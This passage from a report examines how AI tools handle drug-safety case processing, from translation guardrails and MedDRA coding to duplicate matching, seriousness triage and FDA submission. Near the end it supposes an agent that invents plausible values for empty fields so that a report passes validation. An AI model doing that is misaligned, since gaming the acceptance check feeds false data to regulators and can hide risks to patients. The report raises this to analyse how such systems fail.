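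Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in July 2024, performed similarly on a different kind of medical document. In *Llama 3.1 405B Is Comparable to GPT-4 for Extraction of Data*, it extracted details from reports on the surgical removal of blood clots and got 2,619 of 2,800 data points right, or 93.5%. The result matters to drug companies mainly because they can run the model on their own computers and keep patient data in-house. A smaller, 70-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 90.6% with English instructions and 88.2% with German ones, so the language of the instructions can change the error rate.

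Extraction becomes much less accurate when the model has to connect facts. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.921 at finding mentions of adverse reactions when instructed to find and correct its own errors. Katz and colleagues (2026) tested the full task of finding the drug, finding the event and linking the two, using clinical notes already known to contain an adverse drug event. The mean F1 was 0.455, even under a relaxed scoring rule, and linking was the bottleneck. The two scores are not directly comparable because the texts and methods differed. In the jaundice case, extracting "new drug", "antibiotic" and "jaundice" would be easy, but correctly recording which drug the nurse suspected and which one the patient had stopped would be much harder.

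Older software had a similar limit. *ADE Eval* describes a contest in which 13 teams extracted adverse events from drug labels. The best F1 for finding mentions was 0.89, and the organisers concluded that the systems were worth adding to human workflows but could not work without intervention. Drug labels are edited documents in a standard format, whereas a safety mailbox contains typos, forwarded messages and photographs of handwriting.

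Some extraction errors are easy to catch automatically. *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation?* recommends limiting the model to approved terms and checking its output against a fixed structure. These checks would reject "last spring" in a date field but accept two valid dates in the wrong fields. If the software swaps the date the woman started the drug with the date her jaundice appeared, the reaction seems to come first, and the drug seems not to have caused it. A separate rule could flag every reaction that precedes its drug, but only if someone adds the rule before the error occurs.

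None of this shows whether a model makes more mistakes than the people it would replace. CIOMS reports how long manual processing took but not its error rate. For translation, human work has been measured directly, and the results were not good.

### Translating reports

Most companies process cases in English, so a report from Brazil or Japan needs translation first. In a second CIOMS example, a vendor handled reports in 16 languages from 32 countries, and translation took about half the effort of processing foreign reports. In 2021 the vendor introduced an AI translation assistant based on commercially available technology. A human translator checked every translation, and the system learned from the corrections. For Portuguese, the first language, the work fell by about 30%. The vendor later added Chinese, Dutch, French, German and Spanish.

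According to CIOMS, fewer than 10% of the translations now need correction, and the team is considering checking only a sample. The team judged quality partly by BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a machine translation matches a human one. Within six months the assistant scored at least 0.6, which the company treated as equal to a human translator.

BLEU is a poor guide to safety because it measures how closely sequences of words match, regardless of their meaning. If the correct translation is "the patient did not recover after stopping the drug" and the machine produces "the patient did recover after stopping the drug", the output scores 0.61, which passes the company's threshold even though the outcome is reversed. Testers normally calculate BLEU over many sentences, which would make a single missing "not" even harder to notice.

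In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) had specialists examine machine translations of 210 Japanese case reports from the safety database of GSK, which paid for the study. The model turned each report's free text and coded fields into an English narrative. The team compared three open models and chose mT5-XL, a 2020 Google model. They trained it further on about 131,000 GSK case reports in four languages, including 58,855 in Japanese, and on 40,000 general translation pairs.

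The first stage of the evaluation tested the database's existing human translations, which an outside contractor had produced. Bilingual drug safety experts judged 125 of the 210 (60%) correct. Only 29 had no added or missing information. The experts' review provided the reference for the second stage, in which other specialists examined the model's narratives. Two people reviewed each narrative independently, and a senior expert settled disagreements.

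| Problem in the model's narrative | Cases out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Wrong or missing adverse event, or wrong outcome | 149 (71%) |
| Wrong dates or times | 135 (64%) |
| Nonsensical phrases | 135 (64%) |
| Wrong drug name or drug information | 127 (60%) |
| Contradictions | 86 (41%) |
| Wrong time between taking the drug and the reaction | 48 (23%) |
| Wrong dose | 34 (16%) |
| Wrong account of what happened when the patient stopped or restarted the drug | 13 (6%) |

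These figures come from the paper's results table. Its text gives somewhat lower figures for several categories, such as 66% for adverse events. The translations were poor by either set of figures, and reviewers considered only 73 of the 210 cases (35%) clinically accurate. The contractor's 60% is not strictly comparable, because different reviewers were answering a different question. But it means that a company cannot assume its existing process is accurate, and that the model learned from human translations that were often wrong.

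In a preliminary check of 20 translations, experts found 16 acceptable overall and no errors in dates or times. The full sample had 135 date errors in 210 cases. That difference is too large to be chance, so the cases, the reviewers' standards or the system must have changed. The full sample favoured serious cases, which tend to have longer and more complicated histories. A company that relied on the small trial would have concluded that the system translated dates reliably.

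The model is now six years old and far smaller than current ones, so its error rates are weak evidence of how well a current model would translate. The safeguards that Hakim and colleagues built around it are more relevant today, because companies could apply the same checks to any model.

### Three guardrails and what they let through

A guardrail is a check that restricts what a model receives or produces. Hakim and colleagues built three, each for a different kind of error.

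The first guardrail screens for documents that are not case reports, so that the system does not translate them. The model converts each incoming document into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the guardrail measures how far that list is from those of known case reports. A large distance means the document is unlike any of the known reports, and the system can then discard it or send it to a person.

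The team tested the guardrail on 80 real case reports and 25 other documents, including 14 Japanese Wikipedia articles and 7 fake case reports. Given a random pair of one real report held back from training and one other document, the guardrail would rate the other document as stranger about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That may be good enough for prioritizing documents, but not for discarding them. The guardrail measures unfamiliarity, and a genuine report may be unfamiliar because it describes a new drug or a reaction that nobody has reported before.

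The second guardrail searches the Japanese source and the English output for every drug in GSK's dictionary and every reaction in MedDRA. If a name appears in only one of the texts, the guardrail stops the case and sends it for correction. The dictionary links brand names with generic names, so "Veozah" in one text can match "fezolinetant" in the other.

Hakim and colleagues wanted this check to make it impossible for the output to include a drug that was not in the source. They compared its alerts with the experts' notes on 20 randomly chosen cases, and it caught every invented drug name. They argue that software should remove such names before anyone reads the case, because a reviewer who corrects an invented detail may later remember it as true.

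Misspelled drug names could still get through. The guardrail matches only exact dictionary terms, so an output that spelled a drug correctly in one sentence and wrongly in the next would pass the check. The search for reactions found many unmatched terms even in the human translations, possibly because the names of reactions often contain ordinary words. In daily use, this search would probably stop many sound cases.

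Comparing names also cannot detect changes in what the text says about them. It would match "no jaundice" with "jaundice" because both contain the same dictionary term. It would also match "stopped the antibiotic" with "stopped the new drug" if both medicines appear somewhere in each text. It does not catch wrong dates either, which the experts found in nearly two thirds of the cases.

The third guardrail is meant to show reviewers where the model was uncertain. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next one. Uncertainty is low when one option has nearly all the probability and high when many options are about equally likely. The guardrail highlights the most uncertain passages in three shades of red so that a reviewer can start there.

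When Hakim and colleagues averaged the uncertainty over each case, clinically accurate cases tended to have higher uncertainty than inaccurate ones, and cases without drug errors tended to have higher uncertainty than cases with them. They suggest that the model may have been more confident where it was more likely to be wrong. A reviewer who read only the most uncertain cases would therefore have tended to read the better translations and skip the worse ones. Highlighting uncertainty within a single case might still help, but the team illustrated that with one example and did not measure it.

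Only the second guardrail worked as intended, and it did so for one narrow kind of error in a small sample. Similar checks could compare the dates and doses in the original and its translation. Finding a lost negation requires understanding both sentences, so it would take a bilingual person or a second language model, which would make errors of its own.

### Drafting the narrative

Assessors often start with the narrative when they want to understand a case. If a model writes the narrative from the extracted fields, it will repeat any extraction errors. If it writes directly from the source, the narrative may contradict the fields, and someone then has to work out which is right.

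The typical failures are invented details and omissions. In the GSK translation study, 54 of the 210 narratives (26%) contained extra safety information that might change someone's interpretation of the case. One recurring error was inferring the wrong reason for taking a drug. Such details are hard to spot because they are plausible. If the nurse does not mention tests for viral hepatitis, a model might add that they were negative, as they are in many published cases of liver injury from drugs. A reader would then rule out one of the main alternative explanations for the woman's jaundice.

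A lost negation can also make the drug look less likely to be the cause. If "no history of liver disease" becomes "history of liver disease", the report includes another possible cause that the nurse had ruled out.

Newer results on summaries are better. In the GSK literature study, the model's summaries of full articles contained all the relevant safety information in 84 of 89 cases. The failures occurred because the software did not extract text properly from complicated tables. This is a particular problem for safety reports because laboratory results often arrive in tables. If the woman's liver enzymes were listed in a table by date, for example, a shifted column would assign each result to the wrong day.

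Kim and colleagues report that using a model to draft follow-up letters saved significant time at Bayer France. Errors matter less in these letters than in narratives, however, because the letters are mostly questions, while a regulator reading a narrative usually does not have the nurse's email to check the facts against.

One partial safeguard is to require a quotation from the source for every statement, as Nowak and colleagues did for suspected drugs. A reviewer could then see that nothing in the nurse's email supports the statement that the hepatitis tests were negative. Quotations do not help with omissions, however. If the narrative leaves out the antibiotic, every remaining sentence may still be supported, and the reviewer will find the omission only by reading the email.

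## Coding reactions and matching duplicate reports

After the software extracts "jaundice" from the nurse's email, the company has to code the reaction and check whether it already holds a report on the same woman. These two steps largely determine how many patients appear to have had the same reaction to the same drug, and analysts use that count to search for signals.

### How a phrase becomes a code

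MedDRA has five levels. The counts below are for version 26.1 and come from *Adverse events affecting recovery from seasonal influenza vaccination in the hypertensive population*.

| Level | Number of terms | The woman's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| System organ class | 27 | Hepatobiliary disorders |
| High-level group term | 354 | Hepatic and hepatobiliary disorders |
| High-level term | 1,855 | Cholestasis and jaundice |
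| Preferred term | 26,180 | Jaundice |
| Lowest-level term | 87,592 | Jaundice, or "icterus" if the nurse wrote that |

The coder picks the lowest-level term closest to the reporter's words. Each lowest-level term belongs to one preferred term, so the higher levels follow automatically. Analysts usually count preferred terms.

A different preferred term can change what happens to the case:

- "Jaundice" matches what the nurse wrote. It is unexpected, so the case is due in 15 days.
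- "Liver injury" is also unexpected, so the deadline is the same. But it records a diagnosis that the nurse did not make, and an analyst who searches for jaundice will not find the woman.
- "Liver failure" describes a condition that can kill. The deadline is again the same, but a few such codes could start an investigation into a danger that no patient experienced.

The choice of term also affects later cases. If the company adds jaundice to the label, the next similar case will count as expected if it is coded as "jaundice" but unexpected if it is coded as "liver failure".

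Analysts can partly make up for inconsistent codes by searching for groups of related terms. MedDRA version 28.1 has 110 top-level groups, called Standardised MedDRA Queries, according to *Performance of the SafeTerm AI-Based MedDRA Query System Against Standardised MedDRA Queries* (2025). A search using a broad liver group should find the woman's report under any of the three codes. But grouping doesn't correct a wrong comparison with the label, because the company made that comparison before anyone ran the search.

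### How accurate automated coding is

The simplest programs look up the reporter's words in the MedDRA dictionary. *CTG-DB* (2026) tried this on the adverse events in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, and only 18% of the distinct terms matched exactly. Looser matching, which tolerates misspellings and small differences, raised the total to 59%. The remaining terms have to be matched by meaning.

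In 2025 the Australasian Language Technology Association ran a contest in which programs had to match phrases patients had written on an internet forum to the right lowest-level MedDRA terms. *Team MonoLink at the ALTA Shared Task 2025* (Douglas, 2025) describes one of the joint winners, a program that searched for candidate terms with similar spelling or meaning, then had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro rank them using MedDRA's coding rules. The correct term came first for 39.8% of phrases and was in the top five for 78.3%. Douglas judged this insufficient for coding without human oversight, though a list of five that usually contains the correct term could help a human coder.

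These figures probably understate how well a program would code the nurse's email. Forum posts are full of slang, whereas "jaundice" is already a MedDRA term. The contest also counted near-synonyms as errors. The runner-up's developers had trouble separating "night sweat" from "night sweats", but both belong to the same preferred term, so confusing them would not change any count. The final test had only 83 phrases, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. The models are also now more than a year old.

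Accuracy measured on familiar wording can overstate how well a program will code new reports. Naskar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid System for Comprehensive and Consistent Automated MedDRA Coding*, report that their runner-up program chose the right term for 77% of phrases during development but only 34.9% in the final test. They suspect the drop came from a change in wording. In the development phrases, 73% of the words also appeared in the training data, compared with 58% in the final test. Douglas found that over a third of the development phrases were exact copies of training phrases. A company should therefore test a coding program on reports that arrived after the vendor finished training it.

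The training data also contained plain mistakes, such as "general weakness in my calves" coded as flatulence and "mood swings" coded as pain in the fingers. Douglas corrected 81 of the 4,200 training labels by hand.

The most dangerous coding errors are hard to see. A program that must always return a valid term will return the closest one, even if its meaning differs. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (2026) warns that its own mapping rate counts such near-matches as successes. A check that every code exists in MedDRA would accept "liver failure" as the code for a woman's jaundice.

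### Why one patient becomes several reports

Suppose the nurse, the woman's daughter and her hospital doctor all report the jaundice, and the doctor then publishes the case. The makers of the new drug and of the antibiotic both find the article, and each sends a report. If the nurse's follow-up letter arrives without the case number, someone may enter it as a new case, which would give the woman six records.

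The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which maintains VigiBase, uses a program called vigiMatch to find duplicate reports. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version and compares it with the older one.

The program compares two records at a time and scores the evidence that they describe the same case. Agreement counts for more when it is unlikely to be a coincidence. Suppose one report in 20 lists paracetamol, one in 10,000 lists the woman's new drug, and two reports of the same case agree on a drug 95% of the time. A match on paracetamol is then 19 times as likely if the reports describe the same case as if they are unrelated (0.95 ÷ 0.05). A match on the new drug is 9,500 times as likely. The program adds the logarithms of these ratios to combine the evidence from different fields.

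Disagreement lowers the score, but by less for reactions than for drugs, because two people often code the same reaction differently. Missing information generally has no effect. The new version also compares dates, including dates in the narrative, and gives partial credit when they are a few days apart. Its weights for each kind of evidence come from training on pairs that people had already labelled. If the total exceeds a threshold, the program flags the pair as suspected duplicates.

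To save time, vigiMatch scores only pairs of reports that share a drug and at least one system organ class. A coding error can therefore make it miss a duplicate. MedDRA puts jaundice under liver disorders but raised liver enzymes under "Investigations". If the nurse's report contains only jaundice and the doctor's contains only raised liver enzymes, vigiMatch will never compare them.

### How well the matching works

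Barrett and colleagues ran the program on random pairs of reports until it had flagged 100, and a physician judged each flagged pair. They measured recall separately on duplicates that regulators in four countries had already confirmed.

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Older version, drugs | 41% | 24–53% |
| New version, drugs | 54% | 40–86% |
| New version, vaccines | 92% | 80–85% |

The new version is clearly better, but if an agent merged every pair of drug reports the program flagged, nearly half of the merges would be wrong. Part of the difficulty is that VigiBase no longer holds patients' initials, and some confirmed duplicates contain too little information there for even a person to recognise them. A drug company has more detail about its own cases and could probably do better, but Barrett and colleagues did not test the program on a company's incoming reports.

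The worst results came from two African countries. In the first, the older version would have removed suspected duplicates and cut 19,042 reports to 13,363. The physician checked 15 of its flagged pairs from each country and found no true duplicates. The older version used worldwide figures to decide which matches were surprising. A drug that is rare worldwide may be common in a country with a large treatment programme, so reports about many unrelated patients there looked like duplicates. The new version uses each country's reporting rates. It would have removed only 286 reports from that first country, and 6 of the 15 pairs in the new sample were true duplicates.

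CIOMS describes a second system, at an unnamed regulator that is evidently FDA, since the review tool in the example is FDA's Information Visualization Platform. The software first discards pairs of reports with too little in common, then scores the rest using both the coded fields and the narratives. It links high-scoring pairs into networks and splits these into tightly connected groups, so that a chain of partial matches does not put unrelated reports in the same group. Finally, it picks the most representative report in each group and excludes the others from statistical calculations.

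An early version of the system found 77% of known duplicate pairs among vaccine reports, and 95% of the pairs it flagged were true duplicates. Among reports on biologics, which are medicines made from living organisms, every pair it flagged was a true duplicate, but it found only 13% of the known pairs. Later versions did much better, with F1 scores, which combine these two measures, above 0.9 in some tests. By 30 July 2025 the system had screened more than 30 million reports, and it handles about 8,000 new ones a day.

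Safety reviewers can correct a group of matched reports when they study a particular set of cases, but nobody can check all the groups. CIOMS notes that the system did not yet have a solid quality assurance plan and that no one had investigated how removing duplicates affects signal detection.

### How these errors change a conclusion about a drug

Analysts often screen for signals with the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR. It compares how large a share of a drug's reports mention an event with the same share for all other drugs:

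PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports on the drug that mention the event, *b* is the number that do not, and *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other drugs. A PRR of 1 means the event makes up the same share of reports in both groups. A PRR of 2 is a common threshold for further review.

Suppose jaundice appears in 500 of 100,000 reports on other drugs, or 0.5%. The PRR for the new drug then depends on what happened to a handful of records:

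| What happened | Jaundice reports | All reports on the drug | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patients had jaundice, one report each | 2 | 398 | 1.0 |
| The same two patients, plus two undetected duplicates | 4 | 400 | 2.0 |
| Four patients had jaundice, one report each | 4 | 400 | 2.0 |
| Four patients, but software wrongly merged two away | 2 | 398 | 1.0 |
| Four patients, but software coded two as "liver injury" | 2 | 400 | 1.0 |

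The second and third rows look identical to an analyst, although one has twice as many patients as the other. Careful screening also tests whether the excess could be due to chance, and four reports where two were expected would probably not pass that test. The example still shows how few records can change the result for a rare event.

A missed duplicate is generally easier to correct than a wrong merge, because both records still exist. A wrong merge removes the second patient from the count and perhaps from the reviewer's screen. If the software links suspected duplicates without deleting either record, someone can still undo the mistake.

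### Whether human errors cancel out

Critics of automated coding are partly right that a program biases the whole database by making the same mistake every time, while people's scattered mistakes partly cancel over thousands of reports. But this argument leaves out how the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) works and how people actually code.

Coding errors bias the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) when they are more common for one drug than for the others. If a program miscodes half of a new drug's jaundice reports and none of the other drugs', a PRR of 2.0 falls to 1.0. If it miscodes 20% of jaundice reports for every drug, the share of reports coded as jaundice falls by a fifth for both the new drug and the others, so the ratio stays the same.

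One company often handles most of the reports on its own drug, so a coding error in its program could easily affect almost only that company's products. For example, the program might habitually code jaundice as "liver injury" when other companies' systems do not. A human coding team with the same habit would cause the same bias.

Human coding also varies systematically. *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* (Freppel, Benis and colleagues, 2026) examined VigiBase reports on five drugs known to cause interstitial lung disease, a group of disorders that inflame or scar the lungs. In France and Japan, 55% to 96% of the codes were "interstitial lung disease", while reports from the US and Germany more often used "pneumonitis". Coding also differed between patients' and professionals' reports, and a new term, "immune-mediated lung disease", became common after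 2019. Some of these differences may reflect real differences in diagnosis, but they do not look like random errors that would cancel out.

Analysts rarely correct for this. Freppel and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of drug-induced lung disease and found that half searched for individual preferred terms. Only six checked whether their results held up under different assumptions. The reviewers expect similar problems with liver terms and warn that an AI system trained on past codes could amplify the existing biases.

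So human coding is a weaker benchmark than the argument implies. Automation can still spread errors more widely, because if many companies buy the same program, or its vendor updates it overnight, it can miscode thousands of reports in the same way before anyone notices. But a consistent error is easier to fix once found. A company that has kept the reporters' original words can correct the program and recode every affected case, whereas it would have to look for scattered human errors one by one.

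### Side effects that nobody foresaw

Programs learn from past reports, but the most important report may be unlike any of them. Kjoersvik and Bate (2022) discuss this problem in *Black Swan Events and Intelligent Automation for Routine Safety Surveillance*, using "black swan" to mean an unexpected link between a medicine and an event. Such a link greatly changes the medicine's balance of benefits and risks, and people later feel they should have spotted it sooner.

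A report of a medically surprising reaction may contain nothing unusual for a program to process. Cisapride, a heartburn drug, turned out to disturb the heart's rhythm. Many experts had thought this implausible, but the reports contained a familiar drug and a well-known heart problem. Software could have processed them normally and left the surprising combination for analysts to find.

The heart drug practolol caused a previously unknown syndrome that included scarring of the abdominal lining, and early reports described it in vague terms. A coding program would have had no correct code to choose. The same problem arose at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when MedDRA's maintainers had to add 68 terms outside its usual six-month cycle, according to *Pandemic preparedness in vaccine safety and regulation*. Until such terms exist, a program that must always return a code will scatter reports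 of a new illness across several existing codes.

Kjoersvik and Bate also warn that software could mistake a sudden run of similar, unfamiliar reports for duplicates. This is plausible because matching programs give the most points when reports share a rare reaction to a rarely reported drug, and a new signal looks like several patients with the same rare reaction to a new drug. Differences in age, sex and dates should distinguish the patients, but many reports lack those details.

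In an opinion article, two drug company employees recommend that programs be able to return "requires human review" instead of always making a prediction, and that companies decide in advance how much incoming data must change to trigger a human check. They also suggest running two very different methods side by side, since such methods are less likely to miss the same case. They did not test these safeguards, but the results from the two African countries support their concern about duplicates, because the older program there wrongly matched large numbers of similar patients. For a new drug with few reports, a company can have a person check every proposed merge.

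## Judging seriousness and submitting on time

After coding, the company has to work out when the woman's case is due and who must receive it. The hard part is judging seriousness and expectedness. An ordinary rule-based program can do the rest without a language model, using the patient's country and the list of countries where the company sells the drug. If the woman lives in the US and the company also sells the drug in the EU, her case must reach both FDA and EudraVigilance within 15 days.

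### When the reporter does not say "hospitalised"

The nurse wrote in the email that the woman was hospitalised. If the nurse had written "she's home again after three nights on 4B", a program that searches for the word "hospital" would have missed the admission, although any nurse would recognise a ward number. The word also appears in "She went to the hospital for blood tests", which describes no admission. *LiSA*, which describes a program for finding serious reactions in journal articles, notes that the wording of these outcomes depends heavily on context. Its developers found no public data for training a program to do this, so they had medical reviewers label 7,776 sentences by hand.

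The Swedish Medical Products Agency has measured how well software judges seriousness. The agency assesses reports marked as serious first, so a serious report that arrives without the mark can be delayed. In *BERT based natural language processing for triage of adverse drug reaction reports*, Bergman, Dürlich and colleagues (2023) tried to find such reports with BERT, an older type of language model that classifies text but does not write it. They further trained a Swedish version on about 90,000 old reports, then used 14,985 newer ones to develop the classifier. They tested it on 3,443 reports from the first half of 2021, of which 1,170 were labelled serious. The model found 65.8% of the serious reports, missing about 400, and correctly classified 91.3% of the others as non-serious.

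Bergman and colleagues call this close to human performance, which is true of the model's overall accuracy but not of its ability to find serious cases. On a separate set of 200 reports, the model classified 78.5% correctly, and two experienced assessors classified 78% and 80% correctly. But the model identified only 61 of the 93 serious reports, while the assessors identified 72 and 69. Its accuracy was similar because it raised fewer false alarms, which doesn't make up for the missed cases when the purpose is to find serious ones.

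Some of the misses were probably not mistakes. The agency never downgrades an event that the reporter called serious, even if nothing in the text supports that judgment. In several cases the models and the assessors agreed with each other but not with the label. The team had removed every digit from the text to protect privacy, so a laboratory result would have appeared without its number.

The Dutch centre, Lareb, automated the related decision of which reports need in-depth clinical review and which can go straight into the database. In *Natural language processing for automated triage and prioritization*, Lieber, Gosselt and colleagues (2023) trained a program on 70% of 49,928 reports and tested it on the other 30%. The program combines the votes of 100 decision trees, which sort reports by features such as the drug, the patient's age and whether the text contains *ziekenhuis*, the Dutch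 word for hospital. They report a recall of 86.4% and a precision of 89.3%.

Those recall and precision figures are hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy of 84.8%. Assessors had marked 36.5% of the reports as needing review, so the accuracy should be about 91%. The numbers do fit if recall and precision were calculated for the reports that did not need review, in which case the program found about 82% of the reports that needed it.

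New reports would probably be even harder. One of the program's most useful clues was the length of the free text, but Lareb adds follow-up information to the same field, and its assessors request follow-up more often for interesting cases. Longer text was therefore partly a sign that a person had already taken an interest, and a report that has just arrived lacks that sign.

### Missing facts and unclear rules

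The most informative recent test of large language models on a similar decision is *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026), which had 15 models decide whether a hospital must report an incident under Minnesota's list of 29 reportable events. It used 5,074 artificial cases, with real Japanese incident reports as the basis for their setting and style. In 3,455 cases, the description contained every fact the model needed. In 1,362, it lacked a decisive fact, which the model could ask for. In the remaining 257, the facts were complete but the policy was unclear, and the correct answer was "uncertain". Two patient safety experts reviewed 90 cases and agreed with the intended answer in 87.

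| Model | Correct, all facts given | Correct, fact missing | Never asked for the missing fact | Correct, policy unclear | Answered "reportable", policy unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.6% | 92.4% | 9.4% | 65.4% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.8% | 91.9% | 16.0% | 66.5% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 97.0% | 88.7% | 26.2% | 7.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.8% | 67.9% | 77.1% | 6.2% | 75.5% |
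| MedGemma 27B | 60.3% | 38.0% | 99.7% | 0.0% | 98.4% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performed almost equally on complete cases, but GPT-5 almost never recognised an unclear one. A company that tested only on complete cases would miss this weakness. MedGemma, which Google trained on medical material, did worse than the general models, so a medical label doesn't guarantee that a product will do this task well. Newer models have since replaced the best ones in the table and may well do better, but buyers should still test them with incomplete and ambiguous reports.

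The test was easier than a safety mailbox in one respect, because a simulated record system answered the model's questions at once. If the nurse writes only that the woman "was seen at the hospital", the agent should ask whether the hospital admitted her, but the nurse may take a week to reply. The nurse's email already has the four elements of a valid case, so the reporting period has already started, and an agent that waits for the reply may miss the deadline. It has to classify the case on what it knows, ask anyway, and revise the classification when the answer comes.

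### Comparing the reaction with the label

The new drug's label lists raised liver enzymes but not jaundice. To judge expectedness, software needs an accurate list of the reactions on the label and then has to determine whether the reported reaction is one of them.

*Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* reports the largest test of list-making, in which the language model DeepSeek V3 read the side effects section of the official product information for 1,513 medicines with EU-wide authorisation. Two researchers checked its output term by term against the current documents and found it 95.1% accurate. The median medicine had 48 listed reactions, so if errors were spread evenly, its list would contain two or three errors.

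The software's most common error was leaving out a reaction listed on the label, which is safer than adding one that is not there. If it missed jaundice on a label, for example, the company would send FDA a 15-day report that was not required. A wrongly added reaction would look expected when it is not, which would remove the case from expedited reporting in the US.

So precision matters more than recall here, the reverse of the safety mailbox. Painter, Powell and Bate (2025) tested PVLens, a system that extracts listed reactions from drug labels, on 97 US labels. It found 98.3% of the reactions, but only 79.9% of its entries were correct. PVLens includes a tool for experts to review its output. If an agent used the raw list instead, about one entry in five could lead it to treat an unexpected reaction as expected.

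The list also goes out of date. In the EU dataset, companies had added about a quarter of the listed reactions after approval, and half of the medicines had a first change to their product information within about two years. An old list will mostly cause unnecessary expedited reports because it lacks the newer entries.

Deciding whether a reaction matches an entry is harder. The label agent that Lopez and colleagues built first looks for an exact match. If it finds none, a language model judges whether the reaction is medically related to something on the label. For 89.3% of drug–event pairs, scores based on the agent's work agreed with experts' scores on whether the reaction was already listed. The team had set a target of more than 95% in advance. Nearly a quarter of the 1,562 pairs came from a single report, so the result is less reliable than the number of pairs suggests.

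The wording of the question matters in the woman's case. A model asked whether jaundice is related to raised liver enzymes would be correct to answer "yes", and that answer may help someone assess causality. But an agent that reused it to judge expectedness would wrongly take her case out of the 15-day queue.

*Leveraging FDA Labeling Documents and Large Language Model* describes a tool that reads US labels and classifies drugs for liver injury with an F1 above 90%. This broader classification has the same weakness, because knowing that a drug can injure the liver does not show whether its label covers this woman's jaundice.

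### The 60 cases nobody sees

If a company receives 10,000 reports, of which 3,000 are serious, a classifier with 98% sensitivity (recall) would flag 2,940 of the serious cases and mark the other 60 as non-serious. A physician who reviews only the flagged cases would see none of those 60. Reviewing the flagged cases more carefully would remove false alarms but would not recover the missed cases.

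These classifiers usually give each report a score, and the company chooses the score above which a report counts as serious. Lowering that threshold catches more serious cases but also wrongly flags more non-serious ones. The error rates below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Serious cases flagged | Non-serious cases cleared | Serious cases missed | Cases to review | Extra reviews per extra serious case |
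|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 60 | 3,640 | – |
| 99% | 80% | 30 | 4,370 | 24 |
| 99.5% | 60% | 15 | 5,785 | 94 |
| 99.9% | 30% | 3 | 7,897 | 176 |

At ten minutes per review, the last step takes about 350 hours of work and finds 12 more cases. By then people are reading almost four fifths of the reports. A company could reasonably do this extra review for a newly approved drug, where one case may change the label, and choose a higher threshold for a drug that has been in use for 30 years.

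Lieber and colleagues suggest raising the threshold when reports increase and staff numbers do not, so that assessors review only the reports with very high scores. That is defensible for a centre deciding what to read first, but a drug company has a deadline for every serious case, even in a busy month. *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation* ranks hospital incidents by severity instead of sorting them into two groups, which also helps staff choose where to start. But the reporting rules require a yes-or-no decision, so someone still has to set a cutoff in the ranking.

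Human readers would also miss serious cases, about 700 of the 3,000 at the rates of the two Swedish assessors. That probably overstates human error, since the assessors worked from the text alone and some of the labels were doubtful. Still, 60 misses may be an improvement on a company's existing process, though the company would have to measure both to know.

### Sending the report and correcting it

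The company sends the finished case electronically in E2B(R3), an ICH standard format with a defined field for each fact. Under FDA's *Electronic Submission of Postmarketing Individual Case Safety Reports* (2026), companies that use the agency's electronic gateway have had to use this format for marketed drugs since 1 October 2026. Companies without the necessary software can type reports into a web form. According to FDA, gateway users are not allowed to use the form, so they cannot use it as a backup when an automated submission fails.

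The new version records seriousness for each event instead of once for the whole case. This matters because a US 15-day report requires an event that is both serious and unexpected. For example, a patient might be hospitalized for vomiting, which is on the drug's label, and also have a mild rash, which is not. The case contains a serious event and an unexpected event, but no event that is both. A program that assessed seriousness and unexpectedness across the whole case would send an unnecessary expedited report.

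The format also has a code for the kind of study or programme a report came from. FDA now accepts separate codes for patient support programmes, market research and organised data collection on digital platforms. An agent that misidentifies where a message came from will probably enter the wrong code.

When the file arrives, the regulator's system checks it and returns an acknowledgement that accepts or rejects the report. It typically rejects a report because a required field is empty or contains a value that the format does not allow. A rejected report does not count as submitted, so the company has to correct and resend it before the original deadline. If an agent closes the case as soon as it has sent the file, the deadline can pass without anyone noticing. An agent told to get reports accepted might also invent a plausible value for an empty field. The system would accept a report whether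 it said "liver failure" or "jaundice", because acceptance shows only that the file is well formed.

A company can change a submitted report in three ways. If it receives new information, it sends a follow-up version. If it finds that it made a coding error, it sends an amendment, which corrects the record without new information from the reporter. If the case should not exist, for example because it is a duplicate, the company nullifies it. The case keeps the same identification number throughout so that the regulator's database can connect the versions.

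Nullification is the riskiest of these to automate. An agent that mistakes two women with jaundice for the same patient could withdraw a real patient's report after the regulator has accepted it. Amendments are a useful measure of quality because each one records an error that the company found only after submitting the report. A sudden rise in amendments after a software update deserves investigation, but a low number may only mean that nobody is checking for errors.

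### What AEMS changed

FDA launched AEMS on 11 March 2026 to replace its separate databases for drugs, vaccines, devices, food and other products. In its launch announcement, FDA said the seven old databases received about 6 million reports a year and cost $37 million to run. The agency expects to save about $120 million over five years. Companies' reporting duties did not change, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Morgan Lewis.

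HealthDay's *FDA Now Providing Daily Updates on Adverse Events* (2025) reports that FDA began publishing drug reports daily in August 2025, before AEMS. FDA's announcement of AEMS contrasts its real-time publication with the earlier quarterly updates. AEMS extends fast publication to other products and makes the reports easier to search.

Daily publication leaves a company little time to correct a mistake in private. Suppose an agent codes jaundice as "liver failure" and the company sends an amendment 20 days later. If FDA published everything on the last day of each quarter, the wrong version would become public only if the report had arrived in the final 20 days, about 22% of the time. With daily publication, it nearly always becomes public. The amendment corrects the database but not copies that journalists or lawyers have already downloaded.

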